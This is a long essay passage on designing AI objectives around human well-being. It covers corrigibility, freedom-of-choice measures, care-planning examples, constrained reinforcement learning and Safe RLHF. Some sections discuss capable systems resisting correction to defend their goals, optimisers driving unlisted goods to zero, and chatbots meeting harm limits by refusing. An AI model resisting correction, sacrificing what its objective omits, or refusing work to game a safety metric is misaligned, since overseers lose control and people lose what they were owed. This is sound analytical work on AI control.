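Some people would keep well-being out of the objective even if everyone agreed on a theory of it. They hold that flourishing consists in what people do, so no outside system can produce it for them.

*After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, develops this idea through what it calls practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice includes actions, habits of acting, standards for judging actions, and resources. In a healthy practice, acting well by its standards makes it easier to act well in future and improves people's grasp of the standards. The essay summarizes this as "promote x x-ingly".

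Suppose Vera wants to strengthen the chess club. She can play well, go over lost games with beginners, or arrange a match against the next town. Each of these is part of the life of a chess club, and each leads to more good chess. A planner whose objective was the quality of the moves would have a reason to give every member an earpiece and read out a computer's moves, but that would not strengthen the club.

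A designer could try to fix the objective by counting only moves that players find for themselves. The essay replies that people engaged in a practice don't divide it into ends and means in the way an objective requires. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who writes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, and that the best work belongs to a larger story. Someone could turn this into a list of valuable results and a theory of what causes them, but the essay treats that division as artificial.

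The division can also change what goes into the objective. Suppose researchers find that freedom makes people healthier and more comfortable. An analyst trying to reduce human values to a short list of final goals may conclude that freedom matters only because of these effects, and take it off the list. According to The Gradient, people usually treat the discovery instead as a sign that freedom was worth caring about all along. An objective based on the analyst's list would leave out something that people value for itself.

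This makes it hard to translate human values into a score, but perhaps not impossible, since the essay allows that the division can sometimes be made to work. The formula also doesn't separate good practices from bad ones. A feud continues because the families are good at feuding, and the exchange of favours that worries Kazeev and Phan continues because people are good at exchanging favours. The essay says leading to more good mathematics is only part of what makes mathematics good. Something else must explain why a chess club deserves support and a feud doesn't.

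The Gradient suggests that AI support other people's practices, as a couples' therapist supports a relationship without being part of it. But the essay also says that a system devoted to supporting one person or practice might harm others. Vera's assistant might get her more time at the club by taking a carer's hours away from Tom.

The Cosmos Institute, which funds and teaches technologists, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Model and the Tree*, drawing on Mill and Aristotle. Mill compared human nature to a tree, which has to grow according to its own inward forces. Aristotle thought that people become virtuous by practising virtue. If someone else made all the right choices for a person, her life might be pleasant, but according to the essay, it would not be hers in the sense that matters.

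For these reasons, the essay objects to assistants that learn people's values from their behaviour, an idea it associates with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Behaviour may reflect wants that earlier AI systems helped create. It also shows what a person has been like so far, which may not be what they hope to become. If Arthur often loses his temper with his brother and wishes he were more patient, an assistant that learns from his behaviour may help him avoid his brother.

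The Cosmos Institute would still let AI help people think about how to live. An assistant could show a person which options it had left out, introduce her to unfamiliar things, and point out tensions between her commitments. It would need her approval for changes that might affect those commitments, and she should be able to take her data and leave. The essay's test is whether a tool extends a person's deliberation, as a map does, or replaces it.

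These recommendations contain a view of the good life. An assistant that keeps introducing new things because people need them to grow is acting on an ideal of self-development. A nun who has handed her decisions to her order has reason to reject that ideal. The comparison with a tree also supports less than it seems to, because a gardener can water a tree even though nobody can grow on its behalf. Similarly, the planner cannot play Vera's chess for her, but it can drive her to the club and make sure she has eaten. So even if flourishing is an activity, a designer can still build the conditions for it into the objective.

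### Correction as the only aim

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, object on safety grounds to building well-being into an AI's objective. A capable system tends to defend the goal it has, so if designers gave it a slightly wrong theory of well-being, it would have reasons to stop them from correcting it.

They propose a system whose overriding aim is to empower particular people, its principals, to understand, correct and control it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction. The proposed system would have no other goal to defend, would protect itself only to remain useful to its principals, and would shut down when told to.

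Potham and Harms illustrate this with short stories they would use to teach a model corrigibility. In one, the system finds the refrigerator door open, closes it, and tells its principal. If she wanted it open, she can reopen it and warm the food later, but she couldn't undo the spoilage that leaving it open might cause. The system doesn't need to know whether she values fresh food, because it chooses the action that leaves her best able to correct a mistake.

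In another story the principal orders the system to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. Potham and Harms count this as a failure, because the system was pursuing something other than its principal's control. They also count it as a failure if the system refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Both verdicts follow from giving the system a single aim. If concern for others could override an instruction, it could also become a reason to resist correction. The stories are not perfectly consistent, though. A system that fetches coffee is supposed to check that nobody will be upset, which seems to make other people's interests count again.

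Potham also worked with Heitzig on the measure of human power. The robot they describe is meant to increase everyone's power, whereas a corrigible system increases its principal's power over the system itself.

The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. Potham and Harms hope that corrigibility will reinforce itself, because a roughly corrigible system would help its principals find and fix its remaining faults. They want to train models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to see whether models stay corrigible as they become more capable.

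Suppose the planner is corrigible and its principal is the city's head of care. She tells it to save money by dropping the remote houses. It would probably check with her first, since she may not have realised that Tom will go hungry, and a week without meals is hard to reverse. If she confirms the order, it drops him. This objective leaves content and ranking open because she supplies both. She can revise her instructions at any time, but Tom has no way to change them.

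Potham and Harms expect institutions to deal with such cases by certifying principals, auditing their use of the system, and holding them legally liable for what it does. They also want technical limits that prevent certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Engineers could build these limits outside the model, as a filter on its actions, so that the model kept a single aim. But then the whole system would have an aim besides correction, and someone would have to decide which harms the filter stops.

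### Character and judgement

A developer can also ask a system to care about people without giving it their well-being as a quantity to maximise. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, takes this approach to honesty. In the passage that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic does not include honesty in general among the document's hard constraints but wants it to "function as something quite similar".

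The standard forbids Claude from ever creating a false impression, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Anthropic's reasons include people's trust in AI, their ability to settle disagreements, and relationships with AI that respect human agency. People need these conditions to run their own lives, and Anthropic gives them as reasons for a trait of character.

In the earlier example of the retired engineer whose village well has run dry, an assistant with this trait could not tell her that the well still works, or read her only the cheerful letters so that she would assume it does. But a ban on deception doesn't determine which truths to volunteer. To decide whether to mention the well when she hasn't asked, the assistant would need to judge what she would want to know and whether she could still help.

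*After Orthogonality* gives a general argument for treating such aims as virtues. An agent with the goal of making the world more honest might tell one lie to prevent ten, while an agent with a rule against false statements might mislead people with true ones. The essay holds that an agent that cares about honesty promotes honesty honestly, which rules out both. It would treat kindness the same way, and also corrigibility, which it considers unstable as a goal or a rule. It suggests that virtues would survive training better because each good act helps bring about more of the same. Only training experiments could confirm this prediction.

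Judgement can handle cases that no rule covers, but outsiders cannot check it as easily as they can check whether the planner followed the two-day rule. A planner that is required only to be caring can skip Tom's visit because someone else needed the carer more, and Tom will find it hard to show that this was a mistake. A designer could give the planner both a caring character and the two-day rule.

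### Whether the conditions of well-being are left unprotected

The risk in leaving well-being out depends heavily on who gives the instructions. If Arthur's assistant answers only to him, he can tell it what he needs and correct it when it misunderstands him. He loses little if its objective omits his well-being, and the omission protects him from its mistakes about what is good for him. Elsie would do worse with the same kind of assistant because she wouldn't ask it for anything.

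The care planner answers to the city, and its decisions affect people who cannot instruct it. It will have some objective, such as low costs or many visits. Leaving company for Tom out of that objective does not make the planner neutral about it. A theorem on incomplete objectives gives conditions under which optimisation sacrifices whatever the objective omits. A planner that maximises visits will avoid the long drive to Tom's house, even though nothing in its objective singles him out.

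People who favour corrigible systems can answer that protecting Tom is a job for the law. Councillors could adopt the two-day rule and the courts could enforce it, while the planner followed instructions without pursuing anyone's good. This has advantages, since councillors answer to voters and can change a rule without retraining the planner. But Tom lives alone, so a breach might go unnoticed. The rule would protect him more reliably if the planner had to follow it even when the head of care said otherwise. The planner would then have a floor built into it, written by councillors instead of engineers.

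## Whether a structural requirement can be neutral about the good

Councillors who write a floor into the planner still have to decide what people need. The two-day rule protects Tom, but a hermit who had chosen a remote house would find the visits a nuisance. Defenders of structural requirements usually say that such requirements protect the conditions for many kinds of life without favouring any of them. Economists who study freedom of choice have examined a strict version of this claim by asking whether anyone can tell which of two people has more freedom without judging which options are worth having.

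### Freedom as a number of options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compare menus from which a person can choose one option. They want to rank menus by how much freedom each one gives, and they require the ranking to satisfy three axioms:

- **No choice.** All menus with a single option give the same freedom. Someone who can only go to church is as free as someone who can only watch television.
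- **Some choice.** A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- **Shared options.** If neither of two menus includes swimming, adding it to both does not change which menu gives more freedom. Taking it away again doesn't either.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options. Suppose Vera can choose between chess and church, and Tom can choose between a bath and television. Chess alone gives the same freedom as a bath alone, so adding church to both shows that "chess or church" gives the same freedom as "bath or church". Church alone also gives the same freedom as television alone, so adding a bath to both shows that "bath or church" gives the same freedom as "bath or television". Vera and Tom are therefore equally free. The same steps show that any two menus of the same length give equal freedom. A longer menu always gives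 more freedom, because "chess or church" gives more than church alone, and adding a bath to both shows that three options give more than two.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of measuring freedom naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms to find out which one produces the result. If the axioms require only that a second option not reduce freedom, they also allow a ranking that treats all menus as equal. If they also let the order of two menus change when a shared option is removed, an economist can count options up to a limit, such as five, and ignore the rest. All these rankings still ignore what the options are, so Foster traces the result to the no-choice axiom. He thinks the axiom makes sense when an observer can't tell the options apart, but it is much harder to defend when the observer knows what the person prefers.

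In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Sen argued that the freedom a menu gives someone depends on how she values the options on it. A patient who can choose between a corridor, a shed and a stairwell has as many options as one who can choose between three good wards, but it would be odd to call them equally free. Someone who measures freedom by counting options could say that the second patient is better off but no freer. That may be a reasonable use of the word "freedom", but it gives a designer who cares about well-being little reason to maximise the number of options.

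Judging menus only by their best option ignores the value of having alternatives. A resident who can only play chess, which she loves, would be as free as one who could also have gone to church or stayed at home. Sen's distinction between fasting and having nothing to eat would disappear. Foster describes ways to combine the two approaches, such as averaging the number of options with a score for the best one. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that information about preferences should supplement the measure of freedom. However, unless people already prefer the menus that offer more freedom, the combined ranking can place menu A equal to B and B equal to C, but A above C.

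The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the best-known example against measuring freedom by counting free acts, in *What's wrong with negative liberty*. He compared London with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Ivison retells the comparison in *Foucault's Hobbes and the Concept of Liberty*. Londoners can worship as they like, but traffic rules and other regulations restrict them many times a day, while a believer might want to go to a service only once a week. By counting free acts, Albanians could count as freer, which Taylor thinks is absurd. Religion matters more to people than driving through a junction without stopping, so anyone who compares the two countries has to judge which freedoms are significant.

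Counting forbidden acts can make London come out as either freer or less free, depending on how finely one describes worship and driving. A defender of counting might say that Taylor undercounts the acts that a ban on religion rules out, which include praying in the kitchen, praying on the bus, owning a rosary and humming a hymn. But a red light also rules out many acts, such as crossing the junction at twenty miles an hour or at twenty-one. Ivison reports the related worry that it is too difficult to separate and compare all the acts open to a person.

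### Four kinds of tea

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power has a neutrality axiom that treats all goals alike, and this axiom plays the same role as Pattanaik and Xu's no-choice axiom. Unlike Pattanaik and Xu's measure, Heitzig and Potham's also accounts for risk, delay and human error. But when a person can be sure of attaining any one of $k$ goals, their measure gives her $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so the two measures rank such menus in the same order.

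Suppose Vera can spend the afternoon at church or at home with a cup of tea. If the planner's list of goals contains just these two outcomes, she has 1 bit of power. If its world model instead distinguishes four kinds of tea and she can choose any of them, she has five goals to choose from. Her power is then $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, even though the tea in her cupboard is the same.

This matters when the planner decides what to do for her. Suppose she starts with church and one kind of tea, and the planner can either arrange a lift to the doctor or buy three more kinds of tea.

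| What the planner does | Her power if each tea is a separate goal | Her power if all tea is one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Arranges a lift to the doctor | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Buys three more kinds of tea | 2.3 bits | 1 bit |

The planner buys tea if its world model distinguishes the teas, and arranges the lift to the doctor if it doesn't. Both models are accurate. The formula gives no special weight to seeing a doctor or drinking tea, but whoever decides how much detail the model includes determines which one the planner chooses.

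The same thing happens when a choice is independent of everything else Vera does. If she can also pick between two scarves every day, whatever her plans, her power goes up by 1 bit, which is as much as she would gain from having twice as many ways to spend her life.

Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the list of goals from the way language models represent states of the world and common human goals, which would avoid collecting data about what each individual wants. But language models learn from text, and people write in far more detail about some things than others. The hundreds of wines that a restaurant critic might order could each be a separate goal, while everything a nun does in chapel might fall under "praying". She would appear to have less power than he does, and a planner that helps people who lack power would offer her things she doesn't want.

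### What the alternatives bring back in

Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem. They note that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. One of their alternatives removes the separate list and treats every possible state of the world as a goal. In the simplest kind of world, where no two courses of events lead to the same state, a person's power in state $s$ then follows from her power in the states that could come next:

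$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\; 2^{I(s')}$$

Here $\Pr(s' \mid s)$ is the chance that she reaches state $s'$ when she tries to. The 1 represents the state she is already in.

Designers can no longer pad the list of goals, but they still decide what counts as a separate state. If delay is ignored, church and one kind of tea give Vera $\log_2 3$, or 1.6 bits. Offering four kinds of tea instead of one raises this to 2.6 bits, while adding a lift to the doctor raises it only to 2, so the planner still buys tea. Her power now also depends on how the model divides time. If her only possible future is a drive to church, she has 1 bit of power when the model represents the drive as one step, but about 3.5 bits when it uses ten steps, because she passes through ten new states, even though she has no choice about any of them.

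Another approach is to measure how much the options differ. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert proposed something like this in response to Pattanaik and Xu. A choice of four teas would then count for little more than one tea, which seems right. But someone has to decide which differences matter. People have died over the difference between Catholic and Protestant worship, yet a service of each kind in the same building may look identical on camera.

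Heitzig and Potham also consider replacing the plain sum over goals with an average, weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal. The system would start with no information about her goals and adjust the weights as it observed her. A designer could adjust how fast it learns and forgets to get anything between a system that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant that works out what they want. If Vera never cares which tea she gets, the four teas could share the weight of one goal.

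But the weights bring back the problems of learning from behaviour. Elsie grew up learning not to ask for anything, and nobody has ever offered her a lift, so she always stays at home. If staying in and going out had equal weights, making it possible for her to go out would raise her power by 1 bit. If the system had inferred from her behaviour a 95% chance that she wants to stay in, it would raise her power by only 0.07 bits, and the planner would have little reason to offer her a lift.

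If the weights are kept equal, menus are again ranked by how many options they contain. Suppose there are five possible ways to spend an afternoon, scored from 5 for a person's favorite down to 1 for their least favorite. If every order of preference is equally likely, the best option on a menu scores 3 on average when the menu has one option, 4 when it has two, and 4.5 when it has three, whichever options those are. Foster notes that Kenneth Arrow's method of averaging over a person's possible preferences can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count in this way.

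Menus can be compared without any weights. Foster describes a ranking on which one menu gives at least as much freedom as another only if it serves the person at least as well under every preference she might have. If she might have any preference at all, one menu can rank above another only by containing everything on it and something more. This is about as neutral as a ranking can be. On this ranking, unlocking a door for someone gives her more freedom and locking her in gives her less, under any description of the options that distinguishes the two sides of the door. But the ranking can't compare a lift to the doctor with three more kinds of tea, and most of the planner's decisions are like that, because a carer can't spend the same hour on both.

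### Whether a floor favours some ways of life

A floor depends less on how finely a model describes the world, because whoever sets it names a few goods and says how much of each is enough. Choosing those goods raises its own problem of neutrality. In 1973 the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz separately criticised Rawls's claim that primary goods, such as liberty and income, are useful for almost any plan of life.

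Nagel accepted that these goods serve many individual plans, but thought them less useful to people who believe a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. Suppose the members of a religious house want the city to send all their meals to a common kitchen, because eating together is part of the life they share. A planner that brings a hot meal to each member's door meets the floor for everyone but makes that shared life harder to maintain.

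Schwartz gave the example of a socialist who thinks a good life consists in fulfilling work and that having more than a modest amount of money interferes with it. Rawls had said that nobody needs to accept more primary goods than they want, so she can turn down a pay rise. But she still has to live among people who are pursuing more money.

Schwartz's objection has more force against an objective that always favours more of something than against one that guarantees a minimum. The socialist may be happy with a guaranteed minimum, since she wants people to have a modest amount. But a planner that maximised people's power would keep giving new options to a monk who had tried to get away from them.

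In his later work, Rawls accepted that no society can affect all ways of life equally. He regretted that any free society will make some of them harder to pass on, but he did not think this unjust. He asked instead that institutions not aim to favour one view of the good life over another. He also changed his argument for primary goods, describing them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate on fair terms, rather than as things everyone happens to want. People who reject that idea of a citizen have less reason to accept his list of them.

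A designer can satisfy the requirement about aims rather easily, but the planner still buys tea even though nobody built it to favour tea drinkers. So the second part of Rawls's reply matters more for an AI objective. The city can explain to residents why everyone needs food and freedom of movement, and most could accept the explanation whatever their religion. It would be hard to explain to Vera why the number of teas in a world model should count against her lift to the doctor.

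Nussbaum's list is more specific than Rawls's about what people should be able to do, so the charge that it favours some lives is more serious. Her main answer is that governments should guarantee capabilities and leave people free not to use them. Someone who is free to marry, for example, may take a vow of celibacy. She also keeps the items general, so each society can specify them in its own way, and includes freedom of conscience among them. She hopes people with different religions can support the list as a basis for politics without sharing a full theory of the good.

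This answers a nun who wants to live in poverty, because nobody would make her use her capabilities. It doesn't fully answer a community whose way of life depends on its members having few alternatives. Nussbaum wants children to attend school, not just be free to, because they will need the education to have real choices as adults. Some of them will then choose to leave the community. A community that wanted to prevent this could fairly say that the list is not neutral about its way of life. Nussbaum can reply that the children also have a claim to choose, but she would then be putting that claim above the community's survival.

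### Goods that do not fit on one scale

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to how designers turn values into numbers. In *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she argues that AI systems pursue values through non-evaluative proxies, and that no such proxy works across a wide range of circumstances. Her example is Midas, who wanted love, health and happiness but asked for gold. A count of attainable states and a minimum number of calories are both such proxies. Calories are a good guide to whether Tom is getting enough to eat, but a poor guide to whether he enjoys his dinner with a visitor.

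Chang has also long argued that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better than the other but they aren't equally good either. Suppose Vera can spend the afternoon at the chess club or with her sister, and neither seems better to her. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better. But when the club announces that there will be biscuits, it still doesn't seem better to her than seeing her sister.

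A single score can't represent this. If the planner gives both afternoons 6 points, the biscuits raise chess to 6.1, which puts it ahead. If it gives chess 5 points instead, the afternoon with her sister is ahead from the start. Whatever numbers the planner uses, it settles a choice that Vera finds open. The equal weights in the measure of human power also settle it, because equal weights are precise too.

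Some philosophers don't accept that parity exists. They think that "better" is vague in such cases, or that one option is better and Vera can't tell which. On any of these views, the planner has no good reason to choose for her. Chang would leave these hard choices to people. She wants many small algorithms, each for a set of choices where the same things matter. How people make the hard choices would then show the system how human values are developing.

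This works well for Vera's own afternoon, since the planner can ask her. It works less well when the choice is between an hour of chess for Vera and an hour of company for Tom, because they may give different answers and the planner has thousands of such hours to allocate. A floor avoids some of these comparisons by setting a level for each need separately. London and Heidari's model avoids others by letting a person have several best lives with no ranking among them. But when there are too few carers to meet every need, someone has to rank the claims, even if they are on a par.

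### Goods that leave a person cold

Neutrality is hard to achieve partly because theories of well-being have so little in common. But many of their supporters accept the alienation constraint, which Peter Railton formulated in 1986. He thought an idea of a person's good would be intolerably alienated if it had no connection with anything she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Under this constraint, opera is not good in itself for Arthur if it would not appeal to him no matter how well he understood it.

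Philosophers disagree about what sort of connection the constraint requires. One version requires only that the person be able to have some positive feeling towards the good. Hedonists and desire theorists can accept this. Objective list theorists can too if they modify their theory slightly, so that knowledge, for example, benefits people only if they can be glad of it in some way. A designer could therefore build this condition into an objective without choosing between the three families of theory.

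The constraint would require little of the planner. It can rule something out as good in itself for Arthur, but it doesn't determine which of the many things he enjoys matter most, or how his enjoyment compares with Tom's. It also applies only to what is good in itself for someone, so the city can be right to provide dentistry even if nobody finds it attractive. Food, shelter and medicine are worth guaranteeing as means to almost any life, so the constraint has little bearing on most floors.

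The constraint could still prevent some mistakes. If Arthur has been to the opera three times and felt nothing, a planner that respects the constraint has a reason to stop booking tickets, even if experts recommend opera. Elsie's case is harder. If the planner goes by how she feels now, it will conclude that outings aren't good for her. If it goes by how she could come to feel, it has to specify under what conditions, such as after a trial month at the chess club. But a very persuasive system could get people to like almost anything, so without limits on how it may change their feelings, it could satisfy the constraint by changing people to suit its plans.

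### How far each approach leaves the good life open

The table compares three approaches (counting options, guaranteeing a floor, and getting the content from people) on the three ways an objective can be open.

| | Content | Ranking | Revisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting options | Mostly open. Any goal on the list counts, but the list and the world model decide what is a separate goal | Closed. Each goal has equal weight, so parts of life with more detailed descriptions count for more | Closed, unless people can change the list or the system learns weights from them |
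| Floor | Closed for the guaranteed goods and open for the rest | Closed where the guaranteed goods compete with others, and open above the floor | Depends on who can change the list. On one reading of Nussbaum, people can add items but not remove them |
| Procedure | Mostly open, though the designer decides which evidence of people's values counts | Varies. An assistance game learns a single reward, while negotiators can agree to keep some goods separate | Open if people can also change the procedure |

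Counting options relies on judgements that the people affected are least likely to find, although it looks the most neutral about content. If a floor leaves out company, Tom can read the list and complain. But if a world model has a separate state for each wine and only one for all the visits he might have, he would need an engineer to tell him why the planner never sends anyone. A designer who uses a count could reduce this problem by publishing the list of goals and checking whether changing the descriptions changes the planner's decisions.

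A procedure can correct such mistakes, but only if people can take part in it. Tom needs enough to eat, a way to get to the meeting and the freedom to criticise the city once he is there. A designer who wants to leave everything else to the residents therefore has to guarantee at least these things first. This minimum is not neutral either, because it conflicts with the view that people like Tom should have no say.

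## Whether a constraint holds under optimisation

A guaranteed minimum protects Tom only if the planner keeps to it while searching for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose plan A scores 100 and leaves nobody below the minimum, while plan B scores 160 but leaves Tom 4 points below the minimum for food. If the planner only subtracts 10 for each point of shortfall, plan B still scores higher, by 120 to 100, but if the minimum is a constraint, the planner can't choose plan B.

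The city could raise the penalty to 16, and plan A would win by 100 to 96. But if the planner then found a plan that scored 220 with the same shortfall, it would win with 156. A penalty large enough for every plan the city has looked at may be too small for one the planner finds later. The better the planner is at searching, the more likely this becomes. A constraint doesn't have this weakness, provided the planner can tell which plans breach it.

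### When every plan carries some risk

The AI often can't be certain whether a plan will breach the constraint. A carer's car may break down on the way to Tom's house, and sending a second carer only makes it less likely that he gets no dinner. Every plan carries some chance of a breach, so the city can't forbid all such risk without ruling out every plan.

The city therefore has to tolerate some risk, such as a 1% chance each week that Tom falls below the floor. This brings back a trade-off, because to choose 1% instead of 0.1%, the city must decide how many hours of care a smaller risk is worth. The planner will also use up whatever risk the city allows, because it treats a 0.9% risk as no worse than 0.1% and will take the riskier plan for any gain.

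The limit also has to specify a period and a group of people. If the weeks are independent, a 1% risk each week gives Tom a 41% chance of at least one breach in a year. If the city has 1,000 residents and each faces the same risk, about ten will fall below the floor in an average week. A limit on risk still differs from a penalty, because no gain elsewhere can justify raising Tom's weekly risk to 2%.

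### How training enforces a limit

Engineers often describe such problems as constrained Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities for what happens next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$ on the total cost that the policy $\pi$ may be expected to run up:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

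Here $R$ is the total reward and $C$ the total cost. Most training methods need a single score, so engineers combine the two with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$ (lambda):

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

The multiplier works like the weight on a penalty, except that it changes during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the expected cost is above the limit, the multiplier rises and the cost matters more in the next policy update. When the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, though never below zero.

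Suppose the limit on Tom's shortfall is zero, $\lambda$ starts at 10, and each round of training adds that round's excess shortfall to $\lambda$. Plan B wins the first round by 120 to 100, and its shortfall of 4 raises $\lambda$ to 14. Plan B wins again, by 104 to 100, and $\lambda$ rises to 18. Plan B now scores only 88, so the planner switches to plan A and $\lambda$ stays at 18. This process produces a large enough penalty without anyone having to guess it, but Tom goes short in two rounds, which matters if the planner is learning on real residents. And once training stops, $\lambda$ will no longer rise, even if the planner finds the plan that scores 220.

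Suppose the city allows an average shortfall of 1. Choosing plan B raises $\lambda$ by 3, and choosing plan A lowers it by 1. If ties go to plan A, the planner settles into choosing plan B every fourth week. The average shortfall is then exactly 1, so the planner meets the constraint even though Tom is 4 points short of food one week in four.

### Averages that hide individuals

Josef Dai and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2023, under the name Safe RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. It normally combines everything the raters care about into one score, so a very helpful answer can score well even if it is somewhat harmful. In Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Engineers use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model,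 which scores harm. They then train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected cost within a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how training adjusts the multiplier and the chatbot together.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a flaw in constraints on average cost that they call "safety compensation", in which very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Suppose an answer is unsafe if its cost is above zero, and a chatbot gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero even though one answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. More training under the average constraint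 did not make it safer.

Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero before taking the average. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the chatbot fails. During training, their algorithm uses safe answers only to improve helpfulness and applies the multiplier to unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe answers from the same starting model. Peng and colleagues say it may be impossible to find a model that gives no unsafe answers, so they aim for "nearly all" answers to be safe.

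A floor needs the same correction, because otherwise Vera's excellent meals can offset Tom's hunger. But counting only shortfalls is not enough if the city tolerates a small average shortfall. If the floor for food is 5 points and the city has 1,000 residents, an average shortfall of 0.01 points would allow two of them to have no food. The city could instead set a separate limit and multiplier for each resident. Tom's multiplier would then rise whenever he went hungry, however well everyone else was eating.

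Even a limit applied to every answer covers only the data used in training. Peng and colleagues define both kinds of safety over a particular set of prompts. A planner that met every resident's limit on records from five mild winters might still fail Tom the first time snow blocked his road.

Researchers have since tried to strengthen or simplify Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and tries to supply one. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF requires training three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while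 the model writes its answer. It also describes a method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This would show that somebody was far below a floor, but not whether it was Tom every week or a different resident each time.

These methods limit the harm score that a cost model gives a piece of text. A chatbot can usually meet such a limit by refusing to answer, but the planner can't protect Tom by refusing to plan. Some of the experiments are also very small, such as the one in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, which used a language model with 70 million parameters. This research supports the idea that engineers can train a system with a separate limit and shows that the wording of the limit matters, but it doesn't show that training can keep people above a floor.

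### What happens to goods nobody mentioned

A constraint also protects only what it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to everything else. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps optimising that objective until no further improvement is possible.

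If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher. A second theorem gives two conditions under which this leaves the person's well-being below any chosen level. The first is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or leaves the person below that level. This typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

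Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Suppose the levels start at the values in the first column below and cannot be negative.

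| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 3 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Quality of engagement | 3 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity of content | 6.4 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being of the community | 6.4 | 5 | 0 |
| Total value to the designers | 18.8 | 20 | 14.1 |

The system's own score rises throughout, from 6 to 10 to 14.1. The total also rises at first, so designers who checked midway would have no reason to worry.

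A constraint on a named condition changes this result because it raises the lowest level the condition can reach. If the designers required diversity and community well-being to stay at 4 or above, the system would end with both at exactly 4 and the other two at about 5.8. The total would be 19.7, much better than 14.1, but the system would not raise either constrained condition above its required minimum. If the designers constrained only community well-being, diversity would still fall to zero.

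The same could happen to Tom. If the city guarantees him food and company but says nothing about when his carer comes, the planner may send her at five in the morning because the roads are empty. The city could add a rule about visiting hours, but the planner might then save time by sending a different carer each day. Each rule helps, but the city can't be sure that even a long list covers everything.

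The theorems depend on strong assumptions. In the model, reducing one attribute always frees resources and never makes another harder to maintain. But in the city, tired carers make fewer visits, so a planner that maximised visits over several years would have some reason to let them rest. The theorems also assume that the robot always gains from more of what its objective includes, so they don't cover the target ranges that Pihlakas proposes. The result is most worrying for goods that use resources and contribute nothing to the objective, such as Tom's company when the planner maximises visits.

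Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. In one, the robot keeps every attribute outside its objective at its present level, so any improvement in its score also benefits the person. But engineers would have to make it protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. This also wouldn't help Tom if he started with no visitors, because the planner would only have to keep things as they were.

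The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This offers no guarantee if the robot can waste resources, because the robot could ruin something she cares about for a tiny gain before she reacted, so her safest choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot never wastes resources, she can do better by having it increase the attributes that would currently benefit her most for the resources they use. In the example, revenue and engagement are good choices at the start, when both are low. Once all four attributes reach 5, she should stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, if she updates the objective at each stage to trade off the attributes that matter most and least at that point.

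Revision works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond and does not stop her from changing its objective. The model is a strong argument for making objectives revisable, but it includes only one person, and she knows what she cares about. Elsie would not ask the city to change anything, so a planner that relied on residents to report what it had missed would learn little from her.

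### Maximising less

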